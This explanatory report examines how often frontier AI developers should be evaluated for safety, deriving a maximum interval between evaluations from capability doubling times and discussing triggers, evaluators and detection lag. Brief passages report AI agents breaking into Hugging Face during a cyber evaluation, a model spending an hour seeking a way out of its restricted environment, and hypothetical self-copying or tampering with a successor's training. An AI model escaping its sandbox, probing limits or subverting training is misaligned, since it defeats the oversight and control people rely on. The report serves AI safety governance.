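# How often to evaluate frontier AI developers for safety, and who sets the schedule

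## What is being scheduled and who sets the dates

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They test their models for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They also publish risk assessments, and some let outsiders check the work. The developer often decides when to do each of these things and how soon to repeat it.

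Safety evaluations need a schedule because each one describes a model as it stood on one day, with the tools then attached to it and the protections then running. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute calls an independent evaluation a "snapshot" and considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, warns that an audit conclusion that was accurate when reached may mislead in some respects "within days or weeks".

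The developer causes some of this ageing by training the model further, connecting it to web search or other software, letting it take in longer documents, or allowing customers to fine-tune it (train it a little more on their own examples). Users change too, and use the model for things nobody tried in testing. The AI Security Institute adds changes outside the company, such as a third party releasing software that lets the model carry out long tasks by itself, or somebody discovering a new way around its protections. These make the old result out of date even though the developer has altered nothing. Test results may also be getting less precise. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the nonprofit evaluator METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,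 2026).

### Six activities that need dates

Most current dates come from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. In a typical framework, the developer names capability thresholds (abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger protections), lists the protections it will add when a model reaches them, and sets conditions for halting release or further training. In nine of the twelve, the developer also commits to when or how often it will evaluate. Evaluations are only part of what has to be scheduled, and a calendar that groups everything under "safety reviews" will leave gaps.

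| Activity | Question | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do something dangerous? | The developer; sometimes a government institute or specialist evaluator |
| Safeguard test | Do the protections keep people away from the dangerous ability? | The developer's own attack team; outside experts |
| Risk report | How much risk remains overall, and do the benefits justify it? | The developer, sometimes with outside comment |
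| Framework review | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it to the letter? | The developer's leadership and board; outside reviewers |
| Compliance review | Did the developer do what its framework requires? | An outside party |
| Examination by a public authority | Does the company meet its legal duties, and does its account of the risk hold up? | A regulator or supervisor |

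Capability evaluations vary widely in how much work they take. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes common practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In the simplest evaluation, testers compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, they may not need to test further. Otherwise they can check whether the model supplies a skill that most people would need to cause the harm but lack, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding evaluation simulates a large part of an attack. Novices work through the steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helped. Anyone who writes "capability evaluation" into a schedule should therefore specify which kind is due, because a comparison of benchmark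 scores, even if done on time, gives little evidence about a model that outscores all the older ones.

Safeguard tests need their own schedule because safeguards can fail even when nobody changes the model or the software around it. The model's skill at chemistry would stay roughly the same, but its refusal to share that skill can fail overnight once someone publishes a trick that defeats it. Safeguard and capability tests may also need different versions of the model, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor who wants an upper bound on the danger has to test a version with the guardrails removed.

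The developer compiles such results in a risk report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, its own specialists draft the report. They describe what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which protections are in place, and then argue whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. Every report has a coverage date, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the report is complete about anything after it. The coverage date is therefore a better guide to the age of the information than the publication date.

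*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company followed its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. A developer can pass a compliance review with a framework too weak to prevent harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its outside compliance review covers procedure and not substantive outcomes. The paper's candidates for compliance reviewer include the big accounting firms, specialist AI evaluators, consultancies, security auditors and law firms, or some pairing of these. Accountants know how to check a process against a rule, but they may need an evaluation firm's help to judge whether a test of a model was any good.

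An examination by a public authority is distinct because the authority decides what it wants to see and the company has to show it. A government body can also test models without this power. The AI Security Institute describes its pre-release tests as work it does with companies, as a "constructive partner", so they are external evaluations by a public body, not supervisory examinations.

### Who tests, and who picks the day

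The developer's own staff carry out internal evaluations, while people from outside the company, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a commercial auditor, carry out external ones. Staff know the model best and can look at everything, but their employer also wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early to keep the launch date. They also don't consider a company's internal audit department independent, even if it is somewhat separate from the product teams.

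Outside evaluators may be free of the conflict of interest but still see little beyond the public product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR to try to close that gap. An embedded evaluator has standing access of this kind and can start asking questions without waiting for a review date. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

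Who schedules an evaluation is a separate question from who conducts it. Under a developer-set schedule, the developer chooses the evaluation dates, or the events that trigger an evaluation, and can change them. Under an outside schedule, a law, a regulator or another party sets them, and the developer cannot change them alone.

Outside evaluators mostly do not set their own schedules. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. For example, METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, began because Anthropic wanted one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in, and quotes the co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company had started the process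 earlier in the year. By his account METR had complete independence in its conclusions, although Anthropic redacted a good deal of the published text. OpenAI also chose to sign the agreements it made with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and notes that nobody was forcing the company, but objects that the access falls short of what its chief executive had pledged in September.

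The reverse combination also exists, where a law sets the date of a test that the developer runs on its own model with its own staff and facilities. The company can't change the date, but it still controls the result. Anyone judging such a rule has to ask separately whether the deadline is firm and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

Some arrangements are harder to classify. Under Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the company's management, can call for an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic commits to holding one. Management does not control when the trust calls for a review, but the board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its consent. The schedule is therefore still developer-set under the definition above, though firmer than most. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask who could postpone the date without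 asking anyone outside the company.

### One model from training to upgrade

Suppose a developer starts training a model called Heron in January. The developer, the model and the dates below are invented to show when each activity could happen.

Through the winter the developer saves copies of the half-trained model and runs quick capability evaluations on them. These can give early warning, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute suggests also testing when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks. The framework ought to have its thresholds in writing by then, because otherwise the developer could set them wherever it likes after seeing Heron's scores.

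In April the company's engineers begin using Heron to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It calls for capability evaluations of what Heron could do with the access it now has, and for tests of the monitoring meant to detect harmful actions by Heron. If Heron is much more dangerous than the models in the last risk report, the developer should also publish a separate analysis of it, called an off-cycle update, without waiting for the next scheduled report in June. Whether the June report describes Heron depends on whether the framework covers unreleased models.

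The tests that most people have in mind come with the release in July: capability evaluations on the finished model and safeguard tests on the product as customers will use it. A release seldom happens on a single day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the options, so Heron might go to a few selected customers in July and to everybody in August, with time for a check in between.

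In September the developer gives Heron web search and a longer memory for documents, so the July results no longer describe the product. In October an outsider publishes a method that gets around its refusals. The developer then needs to test the safeguards again at once, but may not need a new capability evaluation. A compliance reviewer who arrives in December checks whether the April and July tests took place as the framework required. If Heron turned out to have a dangerous ability that no threshold covered, the compliance reviewer might find nothing wrong, and only a review of the framework would catch the omission. A public authority could examine the company at any point in the year, and its findings in May would differ a good deal from its findings in November.

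A developer that tested Heron only in July would have missed three months of internal use and every change after the summer. Outsiders find the months before release hardest to see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the evaluator Apollo Research, described internal deployment as a key source of benefits and risks, and found that governance of it appeared to be absent. At least one developer, Anthropic, now includes some internal models in its risk reports.

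The dangers at that stage do not depend on customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) names misuse, misalignment (a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend) and security failures. An employee might use an unrestricted model for private ends, and a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself within the company or tamper with the training of its successor. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, as METR reported the following month. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The incident also shows that a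 dangerous-capability test can itself do harm, so the first safeguard checks have to come before the first serious capability evaluation.

### Why people compare AI developers with banks

Like AI developers, banks rely on models that outsiders cannot easily inspect. They use them to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year, and the effects of an error can spread well beyond the bank that made it. Banks and their supervisors have therefore had to work out who checks these models, how often, and with what right of access. Homewood and colleagues list financial services among the industries where outside compliance reviews are common.

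Anthropic has itself compared its embedded evaluators to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the analogy "works against them" because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, while Anthropic has six researchers. Anthropic could add more researchers, but the deeper difference is that it chose its evaluators and admitted them voluntarily, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

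## Calculating the longest acceptable gap between evaluations

The developer or examiner who sets the schedule can calculate the maximum number of days between evaluations from three inputs: how fast capability is growing, how much growth is tolerable after an alert, and how long the developer takes to respond.

### Deriving the limit

In the worst case, the developer of Heron, the invented model from the example above, evaluates it and finds it just below the level that raises an alert, and the next day the developer's best model passes that level. Nobody knows until the next evaluation, so capability grows for the whole gap. It keeps growing while the developer runs that evaluation, reviews the result and puts safeguards in place. The gap and all of these steps have to end before a model reaches the dangerous level.

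The safety buffer B is the dangerous capability level divided by the alert level. If the alert level is completing tasks that take an expert 4 hours, and the dangerous level is completing tasks that take 16 hours, B is 4. The doubling time D is the number of days capability takes to double.

1. After t days, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D).
2. The buffer is used up when 2^(t/D) = B, which happens after t = D × log2(B) days. The term log2(B) is the number of doublings that fit into the buffer: two if B is 4, one if B is 2.
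3. The developer needs e days to evaluate, r days to review and report, and m days to put safeguards in place.
4. What remains is the longest acceptable gap: **T = D × log2(B) − (e + r + m)**.

This example assumes that e is 21 days, r is 30 days and m is 60 days, a total of 111 days. The 21 days is not excessive, since METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. For D, the example uses two recent estimates, 122 and 89 days, which are explained below.

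| Doubling time | Gap with B = 4 | Gap with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 244 − 111 = 133 days | 122 − 111 = 11 days |
| 89 days | 178 − 111 = 67 days | 89 − 111 = −22 days |

A gap of minus 22 days means no schedule is fast enough. Even if the developer began testing the moment the model crossed the alert level, the safeguards would arrive 22 days after the model had become dangerous. More frequent tests can't fix this, because the delay comes after the test starts. The developer has to have the safeguards ready before the model reaches the threshold, which removes m from the sum and makes the gap 38 days. Starting work on safeguards during the review also helps, though less. The 30 days of review then overlap with the 60 days of safeguard work, and the gap is 8 days. Or the developer can halt further training and wider use as soon as the test raises the alert, which stops its own models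 from advancing while it finishes the safeguards.

Each day saved on testing, review or safeguards adds one day to the gap. Doubling the buffer adds D days, so lowering the alert level usually gains more time than speeding up that work. An error in D is multiplied by the number of doublings in the buffer. For a developer with a fourfold buffer, which is two doublings, the acceptable gap is two days shorter than calculated for each day it has overestimated the doubling time.

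The calculation can also start from a proposed interval and give the growth it allows. In the table below, the growth between reviews is 2^(T/D). The last two columns give the buffer each interval would need if the developer took the same 111 days to respond.

| Interval | Growth, D = 122 | Growth, D = 89 | Buffer needed, D = 122 | Buffer needed, D = 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 3.2 | 4.8 |
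| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times | 15 | 41 |

If models became dangerous once they could complete 16-hour tasks, a developer that evaluates yearly would have to set its alert at tasks of about one hour with the slower doubling time, and about 23 minutes with the faster one. Current models passed both thresholds long ago.

### Estimating the doubling time

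Both values of D describe the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure. Researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and worked out how the models' success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the paper's data, the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

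Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With a fourfold buffer and 111 days to respond, those figures allow gaps of 281, 151 and 67 days, so the choice of starting year changes the allowed gap by a factor of about four. The fastest figure is also the least certain, and METR gives no 95% range for it. The range for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which with a twofold buffer allows a gap of between minus 4 and 50 days.

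The permitted gap shrank from 107 days to 67, largely because METR had changed its test. It had enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set and 89 days on the new one.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made similar estimates for cyberattack skills, using a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded even the February trend. Under the formula, with a fourfold buffer, the November estimate would have allowed a gap of 376 days between evaluations and the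 February estimate 175 days. A developer that had adopted an annual cycle in November would have needed to evaluate about twice as often from February.

The worked example uses 122 days, or four months, which is AISI's estimate from METR's 80% data since late 2024, including Mythos Preview. Without that model, the estimate is 4.2 months. AISI doesn't know whether the two newest models are outliers or the start of a faster trend.

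In an eleven-week study of Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on the company's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

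The factor of 1.9 can't go directly into the formula, because it describes an index that rises linearly and so has no doubling time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains the original version of the index and finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. On such a scale the buffer is a number of points, and dividing it by the yearly rise gives the number of years it lasts. If task length accelerated by a similar factor, so that D fell from 122 days to 61, the gap with a fourfold buffer would fall from 133 days to 11.

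The public trend may also lag behind the models developers have in-house. METR's tracker and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues both cover public models. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased, and that the company completed three training runs between July and October.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He points to records from inside OpenAI, where the length of real research tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a serious objection to the estimated length of the horizons, and perhaps to the fastest growth rates. But the same company's data show quick growth at lower success rates. OpenAI's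 *Research acceleration* reports that estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

### How long a model stays in front

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leader would change two or three times in a gap of 133 days and about seven times in a year.

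The seven-week figure describes turnover in the lead, and it would be a mistake to use it as the doubling time in the formula. The lead can change when one company edges past another, and METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measure, thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. Turnover matters more to anyone comparing developers. A report on "the most capable model" will often describe a model that has lost the lead by the time anyone acts on it, and an outside body that examines only the leader will have to keep changing companies.

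### When the test misses the crossing

The calculation so far assumes that an evaluation finds the dangerous ability if it is there. Real tests can miss it, which effectively extends the gap to the next test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates how much delay this could add.

The calculation places danger on a single scale and orders the tests along it from mild to severe. The developer's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test comes out positive. Tests above the model's true level always come out negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Its accuracy depends on the detection rate k, which measures how good the tests are at a given level of danger. If k is constant and the model has moved a distance x beyond the threshold, the chance that the tests have not yet caught the crossing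 is e^(−kx), where e is about 2.718, so the chance falls quickly as the tests improve.

Their examples use a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and models that advance by one point per time step. With a high detection rate, the expected lag is 0.5 steps. With a rate a quarter as high, it is 1.5 steps, and the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 0.1. In a second example, the evaluators have run out of tests for severe dangers, so the detection rate is very low above level 6. This hardly affects the developer with the high detection rate, which nearly always detects the crossing before models reach level 6. The developer with the lower rate now has a 0.4 chance of never detecting it. If the threshold is above level 6, both developers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

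These numbers are only illustrations, because detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations, according to the paper. They still show that the formula should subtract the expected lag from T, along with the other delays. If one step stood for one doubling at D = 122, a lag of 0.5 steps would last 61 days and reduce the 133-day gap to 72. A lag of 1.5 steps would last 183 days and leave no gap.

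Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, replaced some of the invented inputs with data. The model has four:

- **Ability.** Task length doubles about every seven months, and the simulation tests a new AI system every three months from 2025 to 2030.
- **Cost.** On METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run.
- **A full evaluation.** This includes tasks across the whole range from those the system would complete 90% of the time to those it would complete 10% of the time.
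- **A budget.** The evaluator can afford only a fraction of the full evaluation and drops the hardest tasks first.

In each simulated run, the evaluator draws tasks from those the budget allows, the AI system attempts them, and a scoring method estimates the system's ability from the results. Repeating this many times gives the probability of detection at each date. The lag is the median time between when the system crosses the threshold and when the estimate shows it, counting only the runs in which it ever does. The threshold is a task length of 2^20 seconds, about two weeks, which corresponds to 62.5 points under the second scoring method below.

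Bova compares two ways of scoring. METR's method, which fits a curve of success against task length, showed no detection lag even with large budget cuts. The other method, which resembles common practice, uses a weighted percentage of tasks solved, with harder levels counting for more. It worked well only close to the full budget. With less money, the evaluator noticed the crossing late, and it became increasingly likely that nobody would notice it before 2030. The paper presents these results as detection curves and doesn't state a lag in months, so there is no figure to subtract from T.

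The comparison somewhat favors METR's method, because the simulated systems' success rates follow exactly the kind of curve that the method fits, with a fixed slope. Bova found that the slopes of real models varied a good deal. The warning about the percentage score applies regardless, because if the hardest tasks are missing, a system that solves all the remaining ones can still appear to be below the threshold.

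If cost doubles with task length, a full evaluation costs twice as much each time capability doubles. A developer that keeps to its schedule and a fixed budget will therefore run a weaker test each time. A budget that covers a full evaluation today will cover half of one after one doubling and, at D = 122, about an eighth after a year.

### What an evaluation is worth

The formula sets the longest acceptable interval, but the best interval within that limit depends on what evaluations cost. Engineers faced the same problem with equipment such as alarms and standby generators, whose faults stay hidden until somebody checks. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan set out the classical theory of such inspections in the 1960s. More frequent inspections cost more but find faults sooner, and the best interval minimises the combined cost of inspections and undetected faults.

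A simple version of the calculation uses three quantities: the cost of an evaluation (c), the harm done by each day a dangerous capability goes unnoticed (h), and the chance per day that a model crosses the threshold (p). Evaluating every T days costs c/T per day. A crossing happens on average halfway between two evaluations, so it goes unnoticed for an average of T/2 days, and the expected harm is p × h × T/2 per day. The sum of the evaluation cost and the expected harm is smallest when T = √(2c / (p × h)).

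Suppose one crossing a year is likely, so p is 1/365. The best interval is 85 days if the cost of an evaluation equals the harm from ten days of unnoticed danger, and 27 days if it equals the harm from one. Nobody knows h, the harm per day, for a catastrophe, so the theory can't produce a date from scratch, but it is more useful for showing what a chosen interval implies. A developer that tests every 133 days acts as though the cost of an evaluation is about 25 times the harm from a day of unnoticed danger. For annual testing the ratio is well over 100, which would be hard to defend for an ability that could help someone build a biological weapon.

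The fuller theory allows unequal intervals. If equipment becomes more likely to fail as it ages, inspections should come closer together. Similarly, evaluations can be far apart while a model scores well below the alert level, but should become more frequent as its scores approach that level. When the inspection formula's cheapest interval differs from the buffer formula's maximum, the schedule should use the shorter one, because the inspection formula treats harm as a constant daily cost and doesn't account for a dangerous level at which harm suddenly becomes much worse.

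### How far to trust the answer

Task length is only a proxy for danger. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. According to METR's tracker, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR's note on limits reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A doubling time measured on software work may be a fair guide to cyberattacks, which require similar skills, but it is a much weaker guide to how much a model helps a novice in a biology laboratory.

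The readings are also imprecise. In January, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, so the uncertainty about one model is as wide as the whole buffer in the worked example. A careful developer would trigger the alert when the top of the range reaches the alert level. One that relies on the central estimate should divide B by the possible error. Here the true value could be 2.3 times the estimate, which would reduce a buffer of 4 to 1.7 and, at D = 122, cut the permitted gap from 133 days to minus 14. The estimates could also be too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

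The best models are now too capable for current tests to measure reliably. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Bova's two-week threshold is about 18 times higher than that. AISI has the same difficulty. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. If a developer's danger level is above 16 hours, the formula still gives a number, but no current test could confirm that the model is inside the buffer.

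A smooth doubling curve also hides jumps. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. No new model had come out in between. Jumps can surprise even forecasters who know the data well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making forecasts for software engineering that seemed much too conservative only a month later. A jump of one doubling between evaluations shortens the acceptable gap by D days, which is the entire gap if the buffer is twofold.

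A less obvious error is to mix units. Some safety frameworks have expressed the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A fourfold increase in effective compute is not a fourfold increase in task length, so a developer that combines a buffer in one with a doubling time for the other gets a meaningless date. Suppose effective compute doubled every 60 days and task length every 122. A fourfold buffer in effective compute would last 120 days, and subtracting the response time would leave a gap of 9 days. Using 122 by mistake would give a gap of 133 days. The formula works in either unit, provided that B and D use the same one.

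Late detection may already have happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. At the two doubling times used here, capability would have grown by a factor of 1.9 or 2.4 in that time. The threshold was meant to give early warning, so a late finding need not mean that anyone was in danger. But it does suggest that the company and its evaluator could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, which the formula does not allow for.

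An interval may still be worth calculating despite these uncertainties, because the doubling time appears to be more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under one assumption, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The post is a small, one-person analysis, and it could not test whether METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which could bias the result. If the result holds, a 10% error in a D of 122 moves the gap by 24 days either way, to between 109 and 157.

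That is precise enough to rule out some schedules. With a fourfold buffer and 111 days to respond, an annual interval requires a doubling time of at least 238 days. AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months would just have met this requirement. The later estimates, METR's slow trend since 2019, and the growth in OpenAI's records of real research work all imply shorter doubling times. At a doubling time of 122 days, capability grows fourfold in 244 days, so a yearly evaluation would come too late even if the developer could respond the same day.

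## What should start an evaluation: a date, more compute, or an event

Once a developer has calculated the longest acceptable gap between evaluations, 133 days in the worked example, it knows when the next one is overdue, but it still needs a rule for a model that changes on day 10. It can start an evaluation on a fixed date, after a set amount of extra training computation, or when a defined event happens. It can also monitor its models continuously. Each approach misses changes that another would catch, so a developer will usually need several, including a fixed date in case nothing else triggers an evaluation.

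### Calendar dates

Homewood and colleagues compare ways of timing a compliance review. A company that commissions reviews ad hoc can fit them around its other work, which may help it get started. But it can also wait until its compliance looks good, and outsiders have no assurance that another review will follow.

Fixed intervals take away that choice. Annual reviews are standard in many industries, and the paper suggests a review every 12 months in its two more demanding packages of recommendations and ad hoc timing in the minimalist one. The drawback of a known date is that employees may change their practices around the time they expect the reviewer, which the paper calls "review-time behavior". Shorter intervals would leave less time for lapses, but they cost more and wear people out.

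The 12-month interval applies to compliance reviews. A yearly cycle is too slow for capability evaluations at recent doubling times. Compliance can be reviewed less often because it depends on whether staff keep their records and run the tests they promised, and those habits probably change more slowly than models do. But a year is long even for compliance. Given Anthropic's three training runs between July and October 2026, a reviewer who came once a year would have to reconstruct decisions about several models at once.

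The advantage of a date is that it triggers an evaluation even when nobody has noticed a reason for one. A scheduled evaluation can detect the combined effect of ten small updates, none large enough to count as an event, or a new way around the model's refusals that has spread without the safety team learning of it.

Dates are also easy to work around. If the rule is "evaluate every quarter", a developer can release a model the day after an evaluation and leave it unexamined for three months. A rule closes this loophole if it limits the age of the test results for each model in use, rather than the time since the developer last tested anything.

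### Growth in compute

A developer can measure how much compute a training run uses before anyone knows what the model can do, so it can decide in advance to test whenever effective compute has doubled, or quadrupled, since the last evaluation. The developer then tests large new models during training, before anyone relies on them.

Tests triggered by increases in compute can leave long gaps late in a training run. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and uses compute at a steady rate. Tests at each doubling of total compute would fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, with none in the 50 days between the last two. With a test at each fourfold increase, the last gap would be 75 days. These gaps are reasonable if each doubling adds about the same amount of capability, but not if dangerous abilities appear late.

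Hillebrandt (2023) proposed the opposite spacing in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*. Once a run had passed 10^22 operations, automatic checks would come exponentially closer together, and training would stop by itself if the scores jumped. In the 100-day run, such checks might fall on days 50, 75, 88 and 94. A developer with a new algorithm or better data would first train a small model with far less computation, for example 10^19 operations, and compare it with the previous best model. If the small model was already much better, the developer could stop there.

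This short blog post wasn't based on experiments, but its points about measurement still apply. A developer can count operations precisely, but the gain from better algorithms and data varies more, so effective compute is always an estimate. The easiest test to run during training is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data. Loss improves before practical abilities do, so a developer that watches only the loss may not anticipate a dangerous ability.

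OpenAI took a similarly staged approach in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) on hold. Meanwhile, it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

A compute trigger misses any change that makes a model more dangerous without much extra training, such as a new tool or more time to work on each task. It also misses models trained differently from their predecessors but with the same amount of compute.

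### Events

Homewood and colleagues define an event-based review as one that takes place when the company plans a release or has had a major incident. One advantage is that employees who improve their practices for a review do so when the risk is highest. The drawbacks are that companies will resist a review that could delay a release, and that problems can grow unseen if no triggering event happens for a long time.

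Release is the easiest event to define, and companies have built much of their policy on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a model with "High" capability is deployed, but requires them during development only if the model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to fit Californian and EU law, covers models it has deployed externally but only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

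An evaluation at the start of internal use would come earlier, but it can still miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. In one case the model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Internal deployment should therefore start two evaluations, one before staff begin to use the model and one after a few weeks of use.

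New tools and larger compute budgets can change a model's behavior without retraining. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the longer the company's agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their test environment. Some agents had far larger compute budgets than those in OpenAI's public products. A developer could require a new evaluation whenever a model gains internet access, the ability to run code or a way to communicate with other agents, or whenever its compute budget exceeds, say, twice what the testers used.

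A test result can also be the event. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It then required monitoring of all use of Astra with tools, without waiting for the model's release. Events outside the company count too. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a developer that updates its capability forecasts because someone else's model has topped a benchmark.

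Incident triggers have some theoretical support. In the model of *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, an employer pays to monitor a worker whose effort makes accidents rarer, and the best times to monitor depend on when past accidents happened. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as an incident. Everyone can see a release, but an incident starts a review only if somebody recognises it and has the authority to act. Anthropic's off-cycle updates and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, both described in later sections, also depend on such definitions.

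### Announced or surprise reviews

If employees behave differently around a known date, a reviewer might do better to arrive unannounced. Economists treat this as moral hazard, in which the inspected party can make less effort when nobody is watching. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out the conditions under which fixed dates are better than random ones, and vice versa.

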